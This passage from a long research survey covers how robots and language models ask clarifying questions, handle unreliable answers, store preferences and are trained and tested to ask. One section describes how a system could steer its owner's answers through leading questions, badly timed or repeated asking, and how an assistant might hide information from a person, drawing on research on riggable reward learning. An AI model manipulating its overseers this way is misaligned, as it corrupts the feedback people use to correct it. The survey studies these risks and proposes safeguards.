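An error rate of one in five removes two fifths of an answer's value. If the penalty for an interruption is 1.2, the robot should question only the reliable owner.

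If the starting belief is instead a 50% chance that the laptop matters, a perfect answer is worth 1.0, but the less reliable owner's answer is worth nothing. A "no" from that owner lowers the chance only to 20%, where the detour is still as good as the direct path.

Believing an answer too readily can be worse than not asking. Suppose the chance is 80%, so the robot would take the detour without asking. After a "no" from the less reliable owner, the chance is still 50% and the direct path would cost 5 on average, but a robot that treats the "no" as certain takes that path anyway. It will hear "no" 32% of the time, so asking raises its expected cost from 2 to 2.96.

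Errors may also be more common in one direction. A polite owner might say "it's fine" 40% of the time when they do mind, but never say "it matters" when they don't. Hearing "it matters" from this owner is then conclusive, while "it's fine" lowers the chance that they mind only from 20% to 9%.

The robot can estimate an owner's error rate by repeating some questions. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, two answers to the same question will disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. Disagreement on 32% of repeated questions therefore suggests an error rate of 20%. However, an owner who misunderstands the question in the same way each time will give consistent wrong answers.

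### Kinds of error

A single error rate treats all mistakes alike, but they have different causes and the robot needs different ways to deal with them:

| What went wrong | Example | How it shows | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | The owner says "no" but means "yes" | The answer contradicts what the owner has just said or done | Repeat the answer back |
| Inattention | The owner says "fine" while on the phone | Instant replies, or the same reply to everything | Wait, then ask in another form |
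| A misread question | The owner thinks the robot is asking whether it may move the laptop | The answer changes when the wording does | Show two paths, or test the answer on a case |
| A true answer that doesn't hold elsewhere | The owner doesn't mind because the laptop is closed | The owner objects when the situation changes | Limit the answer to that situation |
| No settled view | The owner has never thought about it | Answers drift, and the owner can't give a reason | Take the detour for now, and ask again once the owner has seen both paths |
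| Overseers who disagree | The owner doesn't mind, but the owner's partner does | Each person is consistent, but they differ | Keep separate records, and escalate to whoever owns the laptop |

Asking the same question again helps mainly to catch slips and inattention. If the chance that the laptop matters starts at 20%, one "yes" raises it to 50%, and a second, independent "yes" raises it to 80%. If the owner misread the question both times, the second "yes" adds no evidence and the chance should stay at 50%. Asking the question in a different form makes the owner less likely to repeat the same mistake.

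An owner who says "no" and then objects to a test case, such as a path over the open keyboard, may have been thinking of a closed laptop when they answered, rather than have changed their mind. Similarly, one participant told the robot Simon "yes" about pouring cereal but meant only from a full box. Averaging the "no" and the objection would give a moderate weight that fits neither situation, so the robot should ask how the two situations differ.

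Disagreement between people needs separate treatment because more data won't remove it. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses the restaurant review "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model that is unsure whether this praises the service may have rarely seen such hedged phrases, or the sentence may be ambiguous enough that competent readers would disagree. The paper's method, CREDENCE, measures the model's ignorance by how much five versions of its concept predictor disagree, and trains a separate output to predict disagreement among human annotators. High ignorance is a reason to collect more data, high ambiguity is a reason to send the case to a person, and the model should abstain when both are high.

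On restaurant reviews, the ambiguity predicted by the smallest version of CREDENCE correlated at 0.74 with how often annotators chose "unknown", compared with 0.36 for the best rival method. The ignorance measure correlated much more weakly with the model's errors (0.25), and both correlations were below 0.2 on a data set of emotions. CREDENCE also needs labels from several people for each training example. A robot with one owner doesn't have those, and it should give more weight to what its owner thinks than to whether strangers would agree.

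### People who are unsure

An overseer who can say "I'm not sure" gives the system more information, if the system interprets that answer correctly. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to describe two photographs of birds each. Each description covered 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, which gave 4,984 answers in total. For each group, they selected the plausible options and dragged bars to show how probable each one was.

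Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, partly because they correctly gave zero to many rare options, such as purple. A few people were very inaccurate. On average, participants gave unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. They may have left out minor options to save effort and rounded high probabilities up to certainty. Because these errors are consistent, a system can partly correct for them, for example by treating a stated 100% as somewhat less. Accuracy was measured against averaged labels for the species, which only approximate the truth.

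Annotators' confidence is harder to interpret when they express it in words rather than numbers. An older version of the bird data recorded only whether annotators were guessing, probably right or definitely right. When Collins and colleagues used those answers to correct a model's concepts, the model's accuracy depended heavily on the probability they substituted for "probably". They also had to guess which alternatives the annotator had in mind. Someone who is "probably" right about a dagger-shaped beak may be torn between "dagger" and "pointed" but quite sure that the beak isn't rounded. Spreading the remaining probability over every beak shape made the answers much less useful.

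Even detailed probabilities did not always help. Some human answers corrected a wrong identification, and others made a right one wrong. Training the model on uncertain labels helped it handle uncertain answers later, but too much uncertainty in training harmed it.

Wrong answers do more lasting damage when a system learns from them. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* randomly flipped 10% of the concept labels in the bird training data, or about 11 of the 112 labels for each photograph. Accuracy at naming the species fell by 16.6 percentage points. Flipping 40% reduced accuracy from 74.3% to 4.0%. The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, often including those most important for identifying the species.

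Correct answers given after training did not fully repair the model trained on flipped labels. Correcting every concept brought a model trained on clean data to 99.8% accuracy, but it brought the model with 40% of its labels flipped to only 53.1%, less than the clean model achieved without help. A system that learns from answers should therefore be stricter about the answers it trains on than about those it uses only once. Real mistakes may be harder to handle than random flips, since a person who misunderstands "buff" will mislabel it the same way every time.

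### Failing to use the answer

A model can ask at the right moment and still get the task wrong. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) separates the decision to ask from the correctness of the final answer, using PACIFIC, a set of conversations about companies' financial tables. In one conversation, the user asks for the percentage change in net sales, the assistant asks which product category, and the user says "Frozen Kefir". The assistant then has to find \$1,434,000 for 2018 and \$1,617,000 for 2019 and calculate a rise of 12.76%.

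Su and Healey fine-tuned two small models on such conversations:

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked when the request was ambiguous, before training | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Asked when the request was ambiguous, after training | 68.1% | 71.3% |
| Final answer correct, among the ambiguous requests where it asked | 28.4% | 18.0% |
| Asked and then answered correctly, among all ambiguous requests | 19.4% | 12.8% |
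| Final answer correct, among the clear requests that it answered directly | 38.0% | 35.7% |

The fourth row is the product of the two rows above it. For Llama, 0.681 × 0.284 = 0.194. If Llama had asked about every ambiguous request and succeeded at the same rate, it would still have answered only about 28% correctly.

Su and Healey conclude that the main bottleneck is interpreting the user's reply, but their figures better support the broader conclusion that asking is not enough. GPT-4o played the user and replied "irrelevant" if the model's question didn't match the expected one, so some of the failures after asking came from asking the wrong question. The models also got most of the clear requests wrong, which suggests that they struggled with the tables and the arithmetic. Giving the models the correct clarification regardless of what they asked would show how often they fail to use it.

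The coffee robot could fail in the same way by asking about the laptop, hearing "yes, keep away from it", and then planning a path with the old weight. A simple safeguard is to compare the plans from before and after the answer. If the answer should have changed the plan but didn't, something went wrong between hearing the answer and planning the path.

### Keeping an answer or asking again

Storing answers saves users from repeating themselves, but it also preserves mistakes. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instructs a robot that prepares food to store lasting preferences, such as a vegetarian diet, and to leave temporary wishes in the current conversation. When the user revises or retracts a preference, the robot replaces or removes the entry. Lasting preferences are hard to tell from temporary ones, since "keep the cup away from my laptop" could apply to today or to every day.

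*When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026), which draws on a three-year project with social robots, recommends treating stored knowledge as evidence and recording each claim's source, scope, time, confidence and verification status. If Charlie said ten minutes ago that a door was locked, the robot has a record of what Charlie said, but the door may be open by now. When a new statement conflicted with the stored record, the project's software asked for confirmation before overwriting it. Khalastchi notes that a confirmation corrects the record but doesn't prove a claim about the outside world. For a preference, though, the owner is usually the best source available.

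The coffee robot's entry might then read, "3 March, laptop closed, owner on the phone, said 'no' when asked whether the distance matters, not tested on a case." If the robot recorded only "laptop: ignore", it would lose the details that give reason to doubt the answer.

Robots can lose such details when a language model repeatedly rewrites their notes. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated homes in which a resident fell ill, recovered and fell ill again. The illness changed where the resident left things, and the robot had to find them. The researchers measured how far its success at choosing the right room first fell on the first day of each illness, compared with the four days before:

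| What the robot kept | First illness | Second illness |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every room where it had seen the object | −59 points | −31 points |
| The full history of sightings, read by a language model | −47 points | −25 points |
| Notes that a language model revised each night | −51 points | −48 points |

The robots that kept their sightings coped better the second time, while the one with only notes hardly improved. This part of the study covered three homes, so the sizes of the improvements are uncertain. The notes recorded where objects had gone but never that anyone was ill. In a separate test, the researchers told the robot about the illness, and in seven of eight runs a later revision of the notes deleted that information. The same could happen to an owner's answer. "Keep away from the laptop while I'm finishing my thesis" might turn into "keep away from the laptop", or disappear.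 Raw sightings took up less than 75 kilobytes a day, so a robot has room to keep the exact question and answer alongside any summary.

The robot should rely on an old answer until a new one is worth the interruption. Suppose the owner reliably said that the laptop doesn't matter, and there is a 2% chance each week that this changes. After $t$ weeks, the chance $p$ that the laptop matters is about $1 - 0.98^t$. While $p$ is below 20%, a new answer is worth $8p$ for a single trip. If an interruption has a penalty of 1.2, asking again becomes worthwhile when $p$ passes 15%, in the ninth week. It becomes worthwhile sooner if the robot will use the answer for many trips. A visible change, such as a new laptop, is a better reason to ask than the passage of time.

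Old answers also become less useful when the person or home changes. In *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot chose each hour, over several simulated days, whether to ask or to act on its record of earlier days. Versions that could ask generally inferred people's needs better than those that could not. The trained versions tended to ask when uncertain and to rely more on the record as it became informative. The record was most useful with the same person in stable conditions and less reliable when the person, the home or both changed. The simulated people always answered truthfully, so the study doesn't show what happens when a robot stores a mistake and stops asking.

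The timing of a question can affect how easily people answer it. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied a simulated home, and a robot asked about their belongings either during the task or afterwards. Participants reported less need to reconstruct the context when the questions came during the task, because the objects were still in view. Eleven ranked questions during the task first, ahead of later questions and teaching without questions, although some participants found the interruptions disruptive. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

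### Gaining by steering the answer

So far, the mistakes have been the overseer's own. A system can also cause them, if some answers make its task easier than others.

Suppose the designers score the coffee robot by whatever its owner said last. If the owner says "no", the robot takes the direct path and records a cost of 0. If the owner says "yes", it takes the detour and records a cost of 2. The robot therefore scores better when it hears "no". A neutral question, answered correctly, leads to an expected cost of 0.4. A leading question, such as "You don't mind if I pass your laptop, do you?", might always get a "no". The recorded cost is then 0, but the laptop still matters to one owner in five, so the real expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as if the robot had never asked.

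The robot could get the same effect by waiting to ask until the owner is on the phone and will agree to anything. It could also ask only about trips past a closed laptop, where it expects approval, and treat the answers as permission for every trip. Or it could keep asking whether the owner minds until it hears "no". If an owner who minds says "no" by mistake 20% of the time, the chance of at least one "no" in five independent attempts is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%.

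A robot that applied Bayes' rule correctly would gain nothing from these tricks. It would know that a leading question always gets a "no", so hearing one would leave its belief at 20%. In general, the average belief after an answer $m$ must equal the belief beforehand:

$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{matters} \mid m) = P(\text{matters})$$

For the owner who is right 80% of the time, the system's average belief after asking is 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 20%, the same as before it asked. If a system can expect a question to move its belief in a convenient direction, it is interpreting the answers wrongly. The danger arises when the answer defines the goal instead of serving as evidence about it.

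*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops its theory using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1, and the child adopts whichever goal the parent names. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a process riggable, because the learner's actions change the goal it can expect to end up with.

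In one experiment, agents were trained on a small grid that contained both parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step took 0.1 off an agent's reward. When the agent already knew that the mother would say "banker", it still asked her before collecting the money, and scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have scored by going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent did not ask, because until it asked, it counted each career as half its goal, which made the money worth 5 to it. Measured by the correct goal, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

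Preventing the learner from shifting the average isn't enough. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program can act beforehand to swap which side's victory counts as its reward. The chance of each goal remains one half, but the program will swap them, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change:

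$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $R$ is a possible goal, $h$ is everything the learner has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible world. The learner can use what it sees to work out which world it is in, but its actions can't change which goal is right in that world.

One way to keep an agent from manipulating the answer it learns from is to tie its goal to what would have happened under a fixed policy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write a high one itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers to the reward the envelope *would* have contained had nobody switched the agent on. For the coffee robot, the goal could be what the owner would have said if asked a neutral question at a quiet moment. The robot would then gain nothing by asking a leading question.

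The remedy has drawbacks. The designers must choose the fixed policy beforehand, and in the grid experiment they stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. The robot also has to estimate an answer that nobody gave, using a model of the owner that may be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Overseers want to be able to change a system's goal when they discover a mistake, but that ability gives the system something to influence.

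A system with the right goal may still have reason to control what people see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that share the human's goal exactly, in settings where neither side sees everything. It proves that the best assistant may still choose an action that leaves the human less informed, even when another action has the same effects and hides nothing. One reason is to learn the human's preferences. Suppose a robot offers its owner a red mug and a blue mug, and the red one has a chip. An owner who sees the chip will take the blue mug whichever colour they prefer, so the robot learns nothing about their colour preference. If the robot hides the chip, the choice reveals which colour the owner prefers, and that information may be useful for years.

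This incentive disappears if the human can communicate their preferences directly, which is an argument for asking openly. But Emmons and colleagues find that an assistant may also hide something to signal private information, or withhold details from a person who makes more mistakes when given all of them. A cue that directs attention to the laptop is a mild and open way of withholding details. People who know the assistant's policy can allow for what it hides and still form accurate beliefs, but few owners know how their robot chooses its questions.

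Developers can make it harder for a robot to steer its owner's answers by separating the part of the system that words and times the questions from the part that benefits from the answers. A question can mention what the robot sees without suggesting a reply, as in this example from the EgoAsk study: "What do you usually drink from it?" Developers can also log every question and answer, and replace a random tenth of the robot's questions with a fixed neutral wording. If owners say "no" to 95% of the robot's own questions and 80% of the neutral ones, the robot's wording is probably influencing them. This comparison would not detect a robot that never raises the subject.

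## Training a model to ask

A language model that can recognise an ambiguous request may still answer it without asking for clarification, partly because of how developers train it. Several research groups have tried to change this by rewarding the model according to the results of its questions. Their methods differ mainly in how they measure a question's value and whether they penalise the model for asking.

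### Why ordinary training discourages questions

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on people's preferences. Raters compare possible next replies in a conversation, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rater can judge a finished answer immediately but can't see what a clarifying question would have led to. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that raters therefore prefer complete answers that assume one meaning. In the paper's example, a question about "football" could refer to two sports, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini each picked one and answered.

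*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice of reward matters. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code that also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked what the user wanted. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured the incorrect code. A reward for a correct solution gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. The question scored much higher than the code only when the reward covered the next two or three turns.

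Some evidence suggests that preference training reduces how often models ask questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which preference training was associated with fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions.

Telling a model to ask questions does not work very well. In the experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. REVOIR gets better results from prompts without training, but it needs many extra model calls to estimate the value of each question.

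### Learning from conversations that went well

An early method, STaR-GATE, has the model practise on invented users and learn from its own best questions:

1. GPT-4 reads a task, such as recommending a wine to go with steak, and a description of an invented user. It writes an ideal reply for that user.
2. The model in training, a version of Mistral-7B, sees only the task. It holds ten short conversations with another language model that plays the user.
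3. The researchers calculate how probable the original model finds the ideal reply after each conversation, and keep the conversation that makes it most probable.
4. They train the original model on the questions it asked in the conversations they kept, then repeat the process with the improved model.

After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's final replies better than the original model's on 72% of tasks. The figure peaked at 65% and 62% when weaker models simulated the user, so some of the skill was specific to the user simulator.

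When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they also trained it on GPT-4's ideal replies, it began to make up facts about the user, because those replies used details that weren't in the conversation. Training it on its own replies instead avoided both problems. But every practice conversation contained at least one question, so the model learned what to ask but not when a question was unnecessary.

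### Scoring a question by what follows

Zhang and colleagues scored clarifying questions and direct answers on the same scale. They used real Google searches for which annotators had found several acceptable answers, and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted. If there are four such users and a direct answer satisfies one of them, it scores 25%. If the model instead asks a clarifying question and, after each user replies, gives three of them the answer they wanted, the question scores 75%, so training favours the question. If the scores are equal, the direct answer wins, which discourages pointless questions.

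These are the results for Llama 3:

| Model | Average number of replies | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, after training on example questions | 2 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, with further training on a reward for single replies | 2 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, with further training on later turns | 2 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with training on later turns | 1.57 | 29.1 |

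For Llama 3, looking one exchange ahead helped pick out good questions, but the reward model for single replies did not, even though it had been trained on 3.8 million comparisons.

The model learned what to ask much better than when to ask. With Llama 2, its decisions about whether to ask matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions with the same rate of asking. It was somewhat better at recognising when its direct answer would be right.

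The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones, since they knew the correct answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained it, but a reply can still give a hint. A real user who asks who won a match knows which sport they mean but not who won. Hints may partly explain why asking also raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

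A good result after a question doesn't prove that the question helped, because the model might have done just as well without it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure the difference directly. They stop an agent partway through a task and run the rest several times from the same point, with and without a particular question. The value of question $z$ at point $h$ is

$$g(h, z) = Q(h, z) - V(h)$$

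where $Q$ is the average result after asking and $V$ is the average result when the agent carries on by itself.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights with different arrival times. If it chooses without asking the user anything, it picks the right one in six runs out of ten. If it first asks when the user has to arrive, it picks the right one in nine out of ten, so the question has a value of 0.3, the increase in the agent's success rate.

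During training, this value rises as the agent gets better at using answers and falls as it gets better at guessing. CLEAT therefore trains the agent together with a small controller. The agent learns from the results of the runs, and the controller learns to predict the value of each possible question. When the system is in use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

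With Qwen3-4B as the agent, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten test settings. On a travel-planning test it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best rival method. The agent still scored 59.5% without the controller, so the agent itself had learned most of the skill. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early on, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six settings.

The method requires replaying a conversation many times with the same user and the same hidden goal, which is easy in a simulation but nearly impossible with a person. The controller also chooses what to ask about from a ready-made list.

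### One reward, worked through

CLEAT compares two sets of runs, but a simpler kind of reinforcement learning just pays the model for success and charges it for each question. Let success pay 1 and a question cost 0.1. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ without asking and $s$ after an answer, asking pays when

$$s - 0.1 > p$$

If an answer guarantees success, the model should stop asking once it succeeds more than 90% of the time without help. If it succeeds only 80% of the time even after an answer, it should stop at 70%. Other charges move the limit:

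| Charge per question | Ask below this success rate, if an answer guarantees success | Ask below this success rate, if an answer leads to success 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 10% | Never |

A model that is bad at using answers will learn not to ask. In Su and Healey's tests of questions about financial tables, the fine-tuned Llama model was right only 28.4% of the time after asking about an ambiguous request. At that rate, with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, a question increases the expected reward only if the model would otherwise succeed less than 18.4% of the time. Training could therefore teach the model to stop asking before it has learned to use the answers. One way to avoid this is to train the model to use answers first and add the penalty later.

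The penalty for asking has an even larger effect on a model that can't tell clear requests from ambiguous ones. Suppose 70% of requests are clear and the model gets 95% of them right. The other 30% are ambiguous, and it gets 40% of those right without asking and 95% after an answer. If it never asks, it succeeds on 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 78.5% of all requests. If it has to treat all requests alike, asking every time earns a reward of 0.95 minus the penalty, and never asking earns 0.785. It therefore learns to ask every time at a penalty of 0.1 and never to ask at 0.2, and no penalty makes it ask only about the ambiguous requests.

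A model that can tell clear requests from ambiguous ones gets a reward of 0.92 with the lower penalty for asking and 0.89 with the higher one, and asks the same questions in both cases. Choosing the penalty carefully therefore can't replace teaching the model to recognise ambiguity. Li and colleagues reward the model separately for asking at the right time and for wording the question well. They judge timing against a labelled set of clear and ambiguous requests, and wording by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

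### A robot that asks which cup

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated household robot on requests such as "Bring the cup" in homes with several cups. The robot has to look around, ask yes-or-no questions about colour, size or location, and carry the right cup to the right place. Its reward at each step is

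$$r_t = 10\,[\text{success}] + 2.5\,[\text{subgoal}] + r_3\,[\text{useful question}] - 0.05\,[\text{over budget}] - 0.01$$

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A language model with full knowledge of the home works out in advance which questions would be useful. These share a total reward of 1, so if the task needs three questions, each pays a third. The budget is normally the smallest number of questions that could settle the matter, and the robot pays the 0.05 only for questions beyond it.

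The table shows how often different robots succeeded, first in new homes and then in new homes with harder ambiguities, such as four similar objects instead of two. The last column compares the number of questions the robots asked in the first test with the smallest number needed.

| Method | New homes | Harder ambiguities | Questions asked ÷ questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0% | 0 |
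| Reward for success and subgoals | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |
| Imitation of successful examples | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o with worked examples and a text description of what the robot has seen | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 |

When the robot was rewarded only for success, it asked no questions and never succeeded. It had to find the cups, ask the right questions and deliver the right cup before it earned anything, and it probably never did all this by chance. Rewarding subgoals gave it something to learn from, but it then asked many questions that helped little. It did about as well as a robot that couldn't ask (33.7%), and slightly worse than a program that picked one of the cups at random (37.3%).

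The full reward worked far better, though the robot still asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. This is understandable because the penalty for asking was small. A question over the budget reduces the reward by 0.06, including 0.01 for the extra step, while success adds 10. On the scale of the worked example, the penalty is 0.006, so an extra question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. When Ramrakhya and colleagues raised the question budget, success rates rose and the robots asked even more. How many questions are too many depends on the owner's patience, which the researchers had to put into the reward by hand.

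Restricting the robot to three kinds of yes-or-no question made it possible to calculate the answers and rewards before training. It also meant the robot learned to choose from a narrow range of questions about visible objects.

### Charging for words

CollabLLM, by Wu and colleagues, penalizes the length of the whole conversation instead of the number of questions. It simulates the next few turns after each possible reply and scores the result on task success, the amount of text, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. A long answer full of wrong guesses can therefore score lower than a short question.

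In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the CollabLLM version of Llama-3.1-8B raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant liked that it made them "think of things you never thought of", while another complained of having to repeat information. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from resolving ambiguity, because the training rewarded engagement and a judge may find even unnecessary questions engaging.

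A test on another kind of task suggests that the model did learn to ask too much. After training on programming tasks, it was given questions about a text, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it answered 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%.

### Training on deliberately hidden details

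In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) train an assistant to ask questions without having to judge each one. They take a long description of a photograph, split it into separate details, hide between one and fifteen of them, and have a language model turn the rest into an ordinary request for an image. The assistant questions a simulated user who has the full description, then writes its own description. Its reward is the share of hidden details it recovers, so recovering three out of four gives a reward of 0.75. For each request, the researchers run 32 conversations and reinforce those that score above the group's average.

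When allowed one question per hidden detail, the assistant, Qwen3-8B, recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. Without questions, it recovered about 14% before and after training, so it had learned to ask and hadn't just become better at guessing.

Training fixed the number of questions and never rewarded the assistant for deciding well when to stop. When the trained assistant was free to stop, it usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 points less. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who lost patience, expecting it to learn to ask the most important questions first. This version did no better with impatient users than the one trained with patient users.

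They then tested the assistant on 76 people, who each tried to recreate photographs by describing them and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and the images were closer to the originals. This is good evidence that training on simulated users can help real ones. But the conversations contained more words (267 instead of 195) because the questions were longer and drew longer answers. Limiting the number of questions encourages a model to pack more into each one, and a penalty per question would do the same.

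The people in this study could look at the target photograph throughout, but someone who wants "a nice picture for the hallway" has nothing to check their answers against and may not have decided what they want yet.

### A separate model that only asks

Developers can also train a small model to ask the questions, without changing the main model. *Asking What Matters* describes CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads a software bug report and asks questions before a larger model starts work. The researchers first removed different kinds of information from bug reports and measured how this affected success. Missing error messages seemed to matter most, though the ranking was uncertain. In training, CLARITI receives a higher reward for questions about the kinds of information that matter, and for questions that the person who reported the bug could answer.

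The larger model fixed 36.8% of the bugs with either CLARITI's or GPT-5's questions, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. In *Asking What Matters*, GPT-5 also played the user and judged which questions were answerable, so real users might find the questions harder to answer.

A small model also needs practice in recognising when a question isn't necessary. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) fine-tuned models for systems that look up documents before answering. Their training data include many requests that look ambiguous but aren't. If a user has said "I work in the Northeast division" and later asks when the services of "this division" are available, the model doesn't need to ask which division. The best small model decided correctly whether to ask in 96.6% of the test cases, more often than several much larger models that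 relied on prompts. A model that never asked would have been right in 73%, because most of the cases were clear. When the researchers left the misleading cases out of the training data, accuracy on such cases dropped sharply.

People had to check those examples by hand. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) tries to do without human labels. It gives each request to several language models and treats disagreement between their answers as a sign that the request needs clarification. A second check looks for missing information, and if the two signals conflict, another model decides. To choose a question, the method simulates the user's replies and picks the question that makes the models agree most. This saves labelling work, but models that share a wrong interpretation will agree from the start, just as copies of a classifier can share a shortcut.

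The simplest trigger for a question is an error message. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), when an agent's tool call fails because information is missing, a separate "Clarifier" asks the user for it. This works when a booking form is missing a date, but not when a tool call deletes the wrong folder without producing an error.

An asker that is separate from the main model takes little compute to train and is easy to replace. But CLEAT's results suggest that whether a question is worth asking depends on what the main model would do without the answer, so a new main model may require a newly trained asker.

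### Developers' written rules

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and use them in training. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells its model Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and continuing in the meantime, or making choices that are easy to reverse. Anthropic considers pausing most worthwhile just before a destructive action.

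The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question. In a conversation, the model should normally attempt an answer, state its assumptions and add a short question if it needs one. It should ask first if the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear to attempt.

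Both companies describe the same trade-off as the worked example, but without putting numbers on it. OpenAI's default suits a chat, where a wrong first attempt wastes some of the user's reading time. Anthropic's advice on long tasks deals with agents whose mistakes may be permanent. Both sets of rules would favour the coffee robot asking before it carries a full cup over an open keyboard.

The model still has to learn a written rule through training. If raters apply the rule by comparing single replies, they still can't see whether the question would have led to a better result.

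### From missing details to learned concepts

All of these methods teach a model to ask about something missing from a request, such as a date, a colour or an error message. There is some evidence that the skill carries over to new kinds of request. CollabLLM transferred it from programming to questions about a text, and CLEAT had the best average score in two environments left out of its training, though in one of them its lead over the best rival was small (57.7% against 54.9%). One of CLEAT's other tests used requests based on a false premise, which the agent should question. This is closer to doubting a concept, but the mistaken belief is the user's, not the model's.

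None of these studies trains a model to ask whether a concept it has learned is the one its overseer meant. The usual rewards could discourage such questions. In the tank fable, the network classifies every training photograph correctly without asking. If each question reduced its reward by 0.1, training would teach it not to ask whether the army means tanks or sunshine, although it has learned the wrong concept. Asking would increase its reward only if the reward depended on photographs of tanks under cloud.

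For many concepts, it is also unclear what the right answer would be. Holter and colleagues point out that when a person explains what they mean by "original", there is no ground truth to check the explanation against. All the training methods above rely on a hidden intent that the researchers know in advance.

Researchers could train a model to ask about its learned concepts by making the training data deliberately ambiguous. For example, they could train it on cows on grass and camels on sand, then let it question a simulated overseer whose hidden intent is to sort by either animal or background. They would reward the model for classifying cows in the desert as the overseer intended. After the model had practiced on many such pairs of concepts, they would test it on a new one. If it asked about the right difference, and didn't ask when the data had already settled the matter, that would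 be direct evidence that training can teach a model to question its own concepts.

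## Testing whether a model asks well

A model can reach the right result by guessing, and it can ask many questions without asking the one that matters. A test of whether a model asks well therefore needs cases where the tester knows exactly what is ambiguous. It also has to follow the model from the first sign of the ambiguity to what it does with the answer.

### Planting an ambiguity

A tester can turn the tank fable into a test by choosing the weather in the photographs. In the ambiguous version, as in the fable, all the tanks appear in sunshine and all the empty woods under cloud, so the labels fit both "tank" and "sunny". The clear version has the same number of photographs but includes tanks under cloud and empty woods in sunshine, so the labels fit only one of the two concepts. A simulated overseer wants tanks in half the runs and sunny pictures in the other half, so that a model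 can't score well by always assuming the overseer wants tanks.

The tester then measures four steps separately:

| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The model notices | How often a separate copy of the model, asked whether the labels fit more than one rule, names both |
| It asks | How often it asks before classifying new photographs, in ambiguous and in clear runs |
| Its question separates the concepts | How often an overseer who wants tanks and one who wants sunshine would give different answers |
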